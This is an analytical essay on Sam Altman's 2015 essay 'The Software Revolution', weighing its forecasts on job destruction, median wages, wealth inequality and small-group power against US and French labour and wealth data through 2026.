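# Sam Altman's 2015 essay "The Software Revolution" and its forecasts on jobs and inequality

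## What the essay says and when it was written

Sam Altman published *The Software Revolution*, a short essay, on his personal blog in February 2015. He argues that software is the third great technological revolution, after the agricultural and the industrial. He expects it to create wealth, destroy jobs on a huge scale and put dangerous power within reach of small groups. The essay has three footnotes and no data. It is of interest now largely because ten months later Altman helped to found OpenAI, which went on to make ChatGPT.

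### Altman and the debate in early 2015

When he wrote the essay, Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests small sums in large numbers of new companies. According to Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), he co-founded Loopt, a social networking app, and joined the firm's first batch of startups in 2005. The payments company Green Dot bought Loopt in 2012. In *Sam Altman for President*, the firm's co-founder, Paul Graham (2014), wrote that Altman was appointed because Y Combinator needed to grow. Graham said that starting a company was becoming normal, that there would be many more startups in ten years, and that the firm would have to expand in proportion. Altman's job was therefore to speed up the process he was warning about, and near the end of the essay he calls himself a fan of the software revolution.

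Altman was joining a debate that was already some years old. In *Why Software Is Eating the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2011) had written that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy, and had already called this a "software revolution". He thought it was very good news for America, but conceded that many workers would lose their trades for good and saw education as the only remedy. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, a best-seller in English from the spring of 2014, had drawn attention to wealth. Piketty argued that wealth collects in fewer hands when the return on capital stays above the economy's growth rate for long enough.

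The best-known number in the debate comes from Frey and Osborne (2013) at Oxford, who estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Working with a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine job characteristics such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The 47% is the share of jobs in occupations that scored above 0.7. Frey and Osborne suggested a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two", but they were estimating what machines could do and did not forecast how many jobs would be lost. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, later compared the scores with US data for 2019 to 2024 and found weaker employment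 in the riskier occupations, though wages rose at every level of risk.

Altman mentions none of these writers. He shares Andreessen's view of how far software will reach, but he never mentions education, which was Andreessen's only answer for displaced workers.

### The argument in order

Altman begins by counting three great technological revolutions in history and many smaller ones. A footnote lists the hand axe, writing, cannons, fishing and the atomic bomb among the smaller ones. The industrial revolution created many jobs because its machines needed huge numbers of people to run them. Altman calls this an anomaly and says that people generalize from it, perhaps without noticing, and so assume that technological revolutions leave most people better off economically.

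Frey and Osborne's history partly supports this premise but also shows its weak point. In one artisan shop, two men needed 118 hours of labor to make a plow. A mechanized factory employed 52 workers but needed only 3.75 hours of labor per plow, so the extra jobs depended on selling far more plows. It is debatable whether the industrial revolution was an exception in this respect.

Altman's main forecast, which he draws from this premise, is that software will create wealth and destroy jobs, as technology usually does. He adds that people will probably find new things to do, because human demand has no limit. But he does not accept that the software revolution "by itself" will be good for median wages. Half of workers earn more than the median wage and half earn less. It can stay flat while the average rises if the gains go to people at the top, so it is a better measure of how a typical worker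 is doing. Economists usually track it in real terms, meaning adjusted for inflation.

The labor share, which Altman does not use, is a second measure relevant to the same question. It is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it by dividing workers' compensation in a given period by the value of what the economy produces in that period. The BLS figure was about 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, which cautions against treating all of the remaining 47% as income for owners.

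Altman writes that technology "provides leverage on ability and luck", and so it concentrates wealth. He thinks "drastic wealth inequality" will probably be among society's worst problems over the two decades to 2035. He does not distinguish inequality of wealth, meaning assets such as shares, houses and savings, from inequality of yearly income. In his footnote to this forecast, he says it is good that some people make thousands of times as much money as others, which is a point about income. He also grants that even very poor people live better than they would have a hundred years ago, but he does not think this is enough, because people also live relative to their contemporaries. He adds that he does not resent paying taxes, and that the social safety net will have to grow as technology develops.

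Altman does not think redistribution is enough, however, because it leaves people without "something fulfilling to do". He considers protecting worthless jobs a terrible but popular idea. He thinks finding new jobs for billions of people is a good idea, but almost impossible to plan for because the new jobs will probably be so different from present ones. He proposes no other solution.

Altman criticizes what he calls the current strategy, which is to pretend that "Travis is kidding" about self-driving cars and that Uber will create millions of jobs forever. Travis is Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, and Altman's jibe had a basis in what Kalanick was telling different audiences. The Independent's *Uber plans to replace cab drivers with self-driving cars* quotes him at a conference in May 2014, explaining that rides could be expensive because customers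 were also paying for "the other dude in the car". He said driverless cars were a long way off but inevitable. By January 2015, a month before the essay, Kalanick was promising that Uber would generate over a million jobs around the world that year.

The rest of the essay is about power. Altman expects software to make more power available to small groups, as technology usually does. His examples are synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, and AI. He writes that it is probably already possible to produce a terrible disease in a small lab, and that an AI that could end human life might take only a few hundred people in an office with laptops. He considers the atomic bomb another misleading exception. It is hard to make mainly because enriching uranium takes enormous amounts of energy, so a builder effectively needs a nation's resources. People learned from this that the most terrifying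 technologies stay with governments, but Altman thinks that was an accident of nuclear physics. In a footnote on laser enrichment, he hints that even the bomb may be getting easier to make.

Altman calls the problem "the concentration of power in small groups", but his examples describe power spreading from a few governments to many labs and even to individuals. This ambiguity affects any later verdict on that part of the essay, because a few companies controlling the most important machines would be a different danger from thousands of people being able to make a pathogen, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

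Altman offers a strategy for this problem, though not for jobs. He says that outlawing the knowledge or trying to stop progress will not work, so governments should legislate "sensible safeguards" while well-meaning people work to keep their technology ahead of what bad actors have. For example, new vaccines might counter new diseases, and a good AI might stop a bad one.

### Which claims can be tested

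Altman makes six claims about the future that are definite enough to separate. He attaches a date to only one of them.

| Claim | When it can be judged | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software will destroy jobs on a huge scale | No date given | In part. Employment figures exist, but Altman sets no number and also expects new work to appear |
| Software "by itself" will not be good for median wages | No date given | Only indirectly. Statistics track the wage, but software's effect on it needs an estimate |
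| Drastic wealth inequality will be one of the biggest social problems | 2035 | In part. Wealth shares are measurable; how a problem ranks against others is a judgment |
| Governments will redistribute wealth, and the safety net must grow | No date given | The first half, yes, from tax and benefit records. The second half is mostly a recommendation |
| Uber's driving jobs will not last, and nobody can foresee the new jobs | No date given | The first half, yes, by counting drivers. The second only in hindsight |
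| Small groups will gain more power | No date given | Through individual cases; no agreed measure of power exists |

Altman never says whether he expects fewer people to be working in the end. His sentence about wealth and jobs is consistent with mass unemployment, but also with turnover, in which a bookkeeper loses a job to accounting software and then finds work in a care home, leaving total employment unchanged. His remark about finding new jobs for billions of people suggests that he had something much larger than turnover in mind.

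The words "by itself" make the wage claim hard to disprove in a similar way. The forecast looks right if the real median wage stagnates, but if it rises, Altman could credit a higher minimum wage, a tight labor market or some other cause. A fair test would have to estimate what wages would have been without the software. The claim is also fairly modest, since it could be true even if wages don't fall.

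Altman hedges most of the essay's economic forecasts with "likely", "probably" or "it appears", but he writes without qualification, "We can—and we will—redistribute wealth". He gives no reason to think that voters or legislatures will agree to it. This is arguably his boldest economic prediction, since it depends on politics rather than technology.

### Basic income and AI in the text

Readers can easily project Altman's later career onto the essay, and basic income is the usual example. The Basic Income Earth Network's *About basic income* defines basic income, also called universal basic income (UBI), as a periodic cash payment made to everyone, as individuals rather than households, without a means test or a requirement to be willing to work. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* distinguishes this from a guaranteed income, which is also unconditional cash but goes only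 to selected residents.

In the 2015 essay, Altman writes of taxes, redistribution and a growing safety net, and he wants to do much more for people who are "actually poor". This is closer to ordinary welfare policy than to a payment for everyone. He had discussed basic income in an essay on inequality the year before, and he took it up publicly in 2016 with a research project at Y Combinator. That October, Lashinsky (2016) reported in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle* that Altman wanted to give every human a stipend once robots were doing all the work.

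Altman also does not name AI as a cause of job losses. The essay uses the term only for a catastrophic danger or a defense against one. His other writing from those weeks has the same emphasis. *Technology predictions*, a list of failed forecasts, includes the view that superhuman machine intelligence is ridiculous, which he attributes to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015. In two companion posts on machine intelligence, he calls it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asks governments to regulate its development, but he does not discuss employment. He may not have seen AI as a near-term competitor for office work, since he thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably still decades away, and the recent results that had impressed him were programs that captioned photographs and learned to play video games.

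Altman's one concrete example, the driverless car, does depend on machine learning, because the car's software must recognize what its sensors pick up. Frey and Osborne had already used driverless cars to show how machine learning was moving into work that once seemed safe from computers. But Altman's forecast covers software of every kind, from online shops to warehouse systems, so it should be judged on the record since 2015, not just since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

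## The claim that software destroys jobs and holds down median wages

The forecast about jobs and wages depends on treating the industrial revolution as an exception to the rule that technology destroys jobs. It also depends on a premise Altman never states, that software, unlike factory machines, does not need many people to run it. A mill owner who wanted to double output had to hire more workers, whereas a software company can often serve twice as many customers with almost the same staff. Altman also does not explain how job losses would hold down the pay of people who still have jobs. His 2014 essay on inequality supplies part of the missing argument. In it, he pointed out that a great product can now sell worldwide at once, and he expected computers to take over nearly all manufacturing and most "rote work".

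### Was the industrial revolution an exception?

Altman offers very few normal cases against which the industrial revolution could count as an anomaly. He counts just two great revolutions before software, and the agricultural one also needed a great deal of labor, since farming occupied most of humanity for thousands of years. Some of the smaller revolutions on his list, such as writing and fishing, did not obviously destroy jobs either.

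In 2015, one objection to the essay on Hacker News, the discussion site that Y Combinator runs, was that British industry created work in Britain but destroyed textile work in India and elsewhere. The industrial revolution may therefore look like a great creator of jobs only if we count British jobs alone. Historians disagree about how much British mills caused the decline of India's textile industry, but the mills also ruined handloom weavers in Britain. If the objection is right, the industrial revolution was less of an exception than Altman thought, which makes his general rule about technology more plausible.

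The history of wages poses a different problem for Altman. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen showed that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12%. Pay began to keep pace with output only around the mid-nineteenth century. So for two generations, a technology that needed huge numbers of workers did little for their pay. This weakens Altman's premise, because plentiful factory jobs were evidently not enough to make most people better off, but it supports his conclusion that a technological revolution can enrich a country without raising ordinary wages much.

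The best evidence against the idea that technology normally destroys more jobs than it creates comes from twentieth-century America. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared job titles in successive Census Bureau lists to date new kinds of work. They estimated that about 60% of US workers in 2018 were in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. Few people in 1940 could have described those jobs, which supports Altman's remark that nobody can plan for the new ones. But the study also gives some support to his worry about median wages. Before 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. After that, it shifted towards well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Autor and colleagues also found that automation reduced demand for labor more after 1980 than in the four decades before.

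Altman has used the industrial revolution to support opposite conclusions. In 2014 he took comfort from it, writing that steam engines and factories had put many people out of work, "and yet, again, we found new kinds of jobs". In 2015 he called it an anomaly that misleads people about what technology does. He returned to his first view in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay about the approach of superhuman AI. He expected "whole classes of jobs" to go, but thought people would find new things to do "if history is any guide", and he gave job change after the industrial revolution as a good example. In all three texts, he accepts that some jobs vanish and that people find other things to do, but he has not explained why he changed his mind about whether the industrial revolution is a fair guide to what happens next.

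### Displacement and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo frame the question more precisely. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and separate three effects of a new technology. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces demand for labor (displacement). Lower costs lead customers to buy more, which increases demand for labor in the tasks people still do. The technology may also create new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

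Suppose an insurance office has 100 clerks who each earn $20 an hour and process 10 claims a day, or 1,000 in total. Software takes over the data entry, which was half of the work, so each clerk can now process 20 claims and the office needs only 50 clerks. Cheaper processing lets the insurer cut its prices and sell more policies, and claims rise to 1,400 a day, which requires 70 clerks. The software also flags suspicious claims, and the insurer hires 20 investigators at $35 an hour. The office now employs 90 people, but it would employ 110 if the new work needed 40 investigators. Whether the software destroys jobs on balance depends on how much work it takes over, how much demand grows, and how much new work it creates, and no general rule about technology can determine that in advance.

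The example also shows why Altman chose the median. Suppose the investigators are former clerks and the ten people left over find other work at $15 an hour. The average wage of the original 100 workers rises from $20 to $22.50, but the median stays at $20.

The effect on jobs also depends on how much a machine raises productivity. If it is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, customers see little benefit and buy little more. Fortune (2026) reports a long-running public disagreement between Acemoglu and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which Acemoglu's models give far lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In Acemoglu's own framework, low productivity gains can mean job losses with little to offset them. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) used a similar division for AI and concluded that existing studies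 could not determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' use of AI was still modest.

Altman's wage forecast therefore depends heavily on the words "by itself". Suppose the real median wage rises by 9% over ten years. Software lowered that growth by about six points if the wage would otherwise have risen by 15%, and raised it by six points if the wage would otherwise have risen by only 3%. The published wage series is the same in both cases. Researchers usually try to isolate a technology's effect by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it, but this only measures the difference between the two groups. If displaced clerks move into care work and push down pay there, both groups lose, and the comparison understates the damage. It also misses the gain to both groups if software makes goods cheaper for everyone.

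### US employment and pay since 2015

The official US figures do not look like destruction of jobs on a huge scale. The table uses statistics from the BLS.

| Measure | Early 2015 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on payrolls outside farming | about 141 million | about 159 million |
| Unemployment rate | 5.5% | about 4.5% |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | about 77% | nearly 81% |
| Median weekly pay, full-time workers | $808 | $1,214 |
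| The same in early 2015 prices | $808 | about $880 |

The third row rose, and it is probably the fairest test of whether software has left people without work, because population growth and retirement barely affect it. More recent evidence points to slower growth but no collapse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used pay records through June 2026 and found that employment in its sample of firms had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It found no sign of job losses from AI across the economy.

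Real median pay rose by about 9% in ten and a half years, or a little under 1% a year. When Altman wrote, the same series had hardly moved since 1979, while computers spread through most offices and factories. He was therefore forecasting that a long stagnation would continue, but it ended at about the time he published. Most of the improvement came before the pandemic, when unemployment was falling and many states raised their minimum wages. This series alone cannot show whether software helped or hindered pay growth. If the essay is read as a prediction that typical pay would stay flat, it has been wrong so far.

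### Uber and driverless cars

Altman's one concrete example has also held up badly so far, at least on numbers. He mocked the idea that Uber would create millions of jobs forever. By 2025 more than eight million people worldwide were driving or delivering through Uber's app. Most are independent contractors, many work part-time and many deliver meals instead of carrying passengers, so these are not eight million full-time jobs. Even so, Kalanick's 2015 promise of a million jobs now looks low.

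Driverless taxis are still a small business compared with Uber. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Uber handled about 3.5 billion trips in the third quarter of 2025, including deliveries, or some 270 million a week. That is more than 500 Uber trips for every Waymo ride, although the gap is much narrower in the few cities where Waymo operates. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 and now offers Waymo's cars to its customers in some places.

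Uber is an odd example for Altman's argument, because it is a software company whose product has needed huge numbers of people to run it, as did the factories he called an anomaly. He may yet be right about the drivers. Whether software needs workers depends on what it is for and which of the remaining tasks machines can do.

### AI and entry-level office work

The clearest signs of displacement are among young people in office jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could do their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. For every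 100 young workers at the start, the most exposed groups now had 89 and the others had 110, which is 19% fewer in the exposed groups. This gap is the study's headline figure, up from 15% a year earlier.

Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, with little sign that they were dismissing more of them. The paper also uses data on how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to separate occupations in which AI mainly does the work from those in which it mainly helps the worker. The falls were concentrated in the first group. The paper suggests that language models are good at textbook knowledge, which new graduates bring to a job, and less good at what people learn through practice.

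Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It persists when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against two common alternative explanations. But it shrinks when they control for education, which is hard to interpret because young graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or their education might be what exposes them to it. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and that estimates which control for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The 19% is therefore better evidence that a gap exists than of how much AI contributed to it.

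Two papers from the US Census Bureau reach similar results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares graduates by subject. It finds that those with the most AI-exposed degrees initially had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *You're (not) Hired* compares industries, and finds fewer young workers and early-career hires in the more exposed ones across most of the economy. Hiring seems to have dropped immediately after the release of ChatGPT. The timing fits the AI explanation, but the drop is suspiciously fast for a tool that few firms had yet built into their work. The paper also finds some evidence that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

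*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a broader estimate that covers white-collar workers of all ages. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and a group called RAISE US extended the 2005–2019 trend in US white-collar employment to the present. The trend pointed to about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number was about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. So more than half of the gap consists of expected jobs that employers never created. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

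Evidence from France makes a large effect on total employment look less likely. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the central bank, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Young people looking for a first job could suffer in such a market even if the number of jobs was not visibly falling.

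CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in hiring of young Canadians.

These studies make it likely that AI has reduced openings for young office workers in the United States and France, though nobody has established by how much. The harm to those workers is real but much smaller than what Altman described in 2015. Early findings on pay conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw little change in base pay, while Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found slower real wage growth in occupations exposed to AI.

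### Altman's change of mind in 2026

In May 2026 Altman told Matt Comyn, the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*. He did not withdraw his warnings altogether, and City AM's *'Delighted to be wrong'* quotes him as adding, "And it still may." He was talking about his more recent warnings and did not mention the 2015 essay.

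He gave his reasons on June 1, in an interview with CNBC (2026). He said that the companies he knew that had adopted AI the most were also hiring the most, while those that blamed AI for layoffs tended to use it least. This may be true of the companies he knows, but a fast-growing company is likely to hire people and buy new software at the same time, so AI may not have caused the hiring. The French researchers, who could compare firms more systematically, found no significant difference in either direction. His claim about layoffs has more support, since the French Treasury's economists also noted that firms sometimes blame AI for job cuts they made for other reasons. But Meta, which had just dismissed nearly 8,000 people, was planning to spend at least $125 billion that year, largely on AI, so it hardly fits his description of the firms that blame AI for layoffs.

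Altman also said he had underestimated how "jagged" AI models would be. They do some things extremely well but are poor at supervising long, complex tasks, so a skilled person with a model achieves far more than the model alone. He regretted that OpenAI had advertised one model as outperforming professionals in 44 occupations, when it should have said "at small tasks". Jaggedness is a good explanation of why jobs have survived so far, but it is a weak basis for a long-term forecast because OpenAI and its competitors are working to remove this limitation. His remaining reason, which does not depend on what the models can do, was that people like dealing with other people and want to talk to a person at the company they buy from. That may protect a salesperson or a nurse, but it is less clear that it protects a junior analyst whose work customers never see.

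Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has kept to the gloomier view. In the same week as Altman's remarks to Comyn, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor "at very large scale". In September, Jassem (2026) reported in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* on three levels of disruption that Anthropic had outlined for the US job market. Both companies sell AI, and each has reasons to prefer its own view. Altman said on CNBC that the public finds it "horrible" to hear AI companies promise to abolish most jobs, which is a commercial problem for OpenAI whether or not the prediction is correct. Anthropic, through its warnings, also advertises how powerful its products might become.

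Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a forecast that is easier to check than Altman's. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. The fall of about 11% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured among young workers in exposed occupations is well short of half, but Amodei's five-year period runs until 2030.

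## The claims about wealth inequality and power in small groups

Job figures do not settle Altman's forecast about inequality, because a country's wealth can become concentrated among a few people even when almost everyone has work. He explains the forecast in half a sentence, saying that technology gives people leverage on their ability and luck. Altman thinks this turns small differences between people into large differences in wealth.

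Suppose two programmers in one town, Ann and Ben, write bookkeeping software for local shops. Each installs the program by hand and has time for 50 shops a year. Ann's program is slightly better, so she charges $1,050 per shop and earns $52,500 a year, while Ben charges $1,000 and earns $50,000. Then both put their programs online, where an extra copy costs almost nothing. Each year, a million shops around the world buy one or the other for $20, and because nobody has to wait for Ann any more, 80% choose hers. She now takes in $16 million a year and Ben $4 million. Her program hasn't improved, but she earns four times as much as Ben instead of 5% more. Programmers in other towns, who had customers only because Ann could not reach them, may sell nothing.

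Luck can have the same effect. If the programs are equally good but Ann's came out a month earlier and shops prefer the one their accountant already knows, the market may split just as unevenly. Income also turns into wealth quickly here. If investors value Ann's business at ten times its yearly sales, she is worth $160 million on paper.

The economist Sherwin Rosen had described this mechanism in *The Economics of Superstars* in 1981. Altman presents it as the way technology drives inequality, but the 2015 essay leaves out a qualification he had made in a footnote to his 2014 essay. There he conceded that inequality had other important causes, such as that having money makes it easier to make more. That cause is close to Piketty's argument and does not depend on new technology.

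### Poverty and relative position

Altman concedes to defenders of inequality that highly paid people produce cheap services for the poor, but still thinks relative living standards matter. In his 2014 essay, he wrote that a poor person today may be much better off than a king was 500 years ago, but that people compare themselves with the richest of their own time.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had given the best-known reply in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), arguing that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more. Paul Graham, who had chosen Altman to run Y Combinator, argued similarly in his 2016 essay *Economic Inequality* for attacking poverty directly rather than wealth.

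Frankfurt could grant that people resent large gaps, as Altman observes, and answer that the resentment is a mistake. A better objection to Frankfurt is that relative wealth has practical effects. When rich buyers bid up the prices of a fixed number of houses near good jobs, everyone else pays more or moves away, and large fortunes can also buy political influence. Altman makes neither argument in the 2015 essay, and Frankfurt could accept its practical suggestion to do much more for people who are actually poor.

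### Wealth, income and the labor share since 2015

The main record of American wealth is the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. They combine quarterly totals for the whole economy with a household survey the Fed runs every three years, so the figures between surveys are partly estimates. The table adds two measures of income. The Gini index ranges from 0, if every household has the same income, to 1, if one household has all of it.

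| Measure (United States) | Around 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth held by the top 1% | about 30% | 32.5% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of wealth held by the bottom half | about 1% | 2.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Gini index of household income before tax | about 0.48 | a little under 0.49 (2024) |
| Labor share | about 56% | about 53% (second quarter of 2026) |

The top 1% hold 32.5% of U.S. household wealth, the highest share since the series began in 1989 (Beren, 2026). But most of the increase since 1990, when the share was 22.5% (CT Mirror, 2026), came before Altman's essay. The share rose by seven or eight points in the 25 years before he wrote and by two or three in the 11 years since. Wealth inequality levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s, then rose again during three years of large stock market gains, according to Bloomberg's *Rich Americans Had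 a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

The bottom half's share of wealth also rose, which Altman's account does not predict. That share had fallen to 0.4% by 2011, after the housing crash, according to the data site Voronoi. Ensign and Lahart's Wall Street Journal article *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (2026) found that the bottom half's wealth had grown faster in percentage terms than any other group's since the end of 2019, because home values rose and the government paid pandemic relief. Since the top and bottom both gained share after 2015, the share held by the households in between fell.

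In dollars, the bottom half's net worth was $4.28 trillion in mid-2026, or about $63,000 per household, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%*. The average household in the top 0.1% has more than $200 million, over 3,000 times as much. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68%. The members of the top 0.1% are not mainly software founders. Ensign and Lahart write that they are more likely to own a string of car dealerships or to live off inherited investments.

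Income inequality has changed less, at least on the Census Bureau's Gini index, which captures very high incomes poorly. But the Fed's household survey found a sharp rise around the time of the essay. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances 2013-2016*, a set of slides on the results, puts the top 1%'s share of income at 23.8% in 2016, four percentage points more than in 2013.

In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated that the years after 2020 had reversed roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the wage gap between workers near the top of the wage scale and those near the bottom. Employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and low-paid workers, especially young people without degrees, could easily leave for a better-paid job. This happened while offices and shops were moving more of their business online, so software evidently does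 not widen wage gaps under all conditions. The finding reveals little about the top 1%, whose wealth comes mostly from what they own. The narrowing may not last. By 2025, the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker showed raises for low earners falling behind those for high earners again.

### How much of the change is due to software?

Rising stock prices explain much of the recent increase in the top 1%'s share of wealth. Suppose households own $100 in total, with $33 of it in stocks, the proportion that Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) gives for the end of 2025. The top 1% owns $32 of the total, including half of the stocks. If stock prices rise by 20% and nothing else changes, the top 1% has $35.30 out of $106.60, which raises its share from 32% to 33%. If prices fall by 20% instead, its share drops below 31%. A bad year on the stock market could therefore undo much of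 the increase since 2015.

Something like the first case happened in the second quarter of 2026. *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026) reports that household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion, and the value of stocks that households own directly or indirectly rose by $10.7 trillion. The top 1%'s share of net worth rose from 31.7% to 32.5% in those three months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*.

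But Axios attributes the rally largely to AI, so the rise in stock prices is itself partly an effect of software. Investors are paying for profits they expect AI companies to make later. Altman's mechanism will account for much of the record if those profits arrive, but much of the wealth will disappear if they don't.

Economists who study inequality disagree about the rest. CT Mirror quotes Emmanuel Saez of the University of California, Berkeley, who attributes the current spike mainly to the stock market, and Piketty, who says "it's all due to policies". Piketty's own estimates, which use different methods from the Fed's, partly support him. They show that the richest 1% held nearly half of American wealth in 1928, long before software, and a much smaller share during the decades of high top tax rates that followed. The share began to rise again in the 1970s. So extreme concentration does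 not require software, and taxes can probably limit it. This history cannot show how much software would have raised the top share if tax rates had stayed high.

Research on the labor share gives Altman's mechanism better support. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found that the labor share fell most in industries where a few firms had captured more of the sales. Those firms pay out a smaller part of their revenue in wages, much as Ann's business would. But in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2020), Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued that the long decline comes from a change in accounting. Statisticians now count spending on software and research as investment, which adds to measured national income but not to wages.

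Altman has moved from gaps between individuals towards the division between workers and owners. In March 2026, he told an infrastructure conference that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that he said this changes if it is hard "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI models, and that he did not think anyone knew what to do about it. This argument is bleaker than the 2015 one about leverage, in which technology multiplied the rewards of ability. If machines can do the work, ability loses value and ownership of the machines matters more. Low-paid workers won raises after 2020 because employers could not easily replace them, but an employer with a cheap machine has less reason to match a better offer.

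### Two meanings of concentrated power

Altman's phrase "concentration of power in small groups" could refer to dangerous capabilities spreading to small groups or to a few organizations gaining control. The difference matters for policy because reducing one risk can increase the other. If governments let only a few trusted companies build the most capable AI, fewer criminals can get it, but those companies become more powerful.

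Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced systems. He would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. That would limit the companies' control, though it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

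In 2015 Altman was plainly thinking of the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### Laptops, data centers and the atomic bomb

Nobody has built an AI that could end human life, so Altman's example of a few hundred people with laptops cannot be tested directly, but it can be compared with what companies need to build the most capable systems. Altman was roughly right about the number of people, since OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, list a few hundred contributors. He was badly wrong about the equipment, because building these systems takes far more than laptops.

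In June 2026 CNBC interviewed Altman at a data center under construction in Saline, Michigan, which will draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The site and buildings cost $16 billion, and the equipment will cost at least $30 billion more. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. The comparison slightly exaggerates the cost of making a model, because OpenAI will also use sites like this to serve its customers. But frontier AI now resembles uranium enrichment, which Altman had called an idiosyncrasy of nuclear technology. Both need huge amounts of energy and a budget that few organizations have, though the organizations building frontier AI are companies.

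In September 2025 Altman wrote that he wanted OpenAI to be able to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At the Michigan price per gigawatt, that would cost more than $2 trillion a year.

Altman now also uses the nuclear comparison he once rejected. On CNBC he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as an example of countries agreeing not to take global risks. A week later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. Nuclear inspection is feasible partly because enrichment plants are hard to hide. An AI agency could monitor gigawatt data centers in a similar way, but it could do very little to monitor people working on laptops in offices.

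But training costs for a given level of ability are falling fast, which helps Altman's case. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year.

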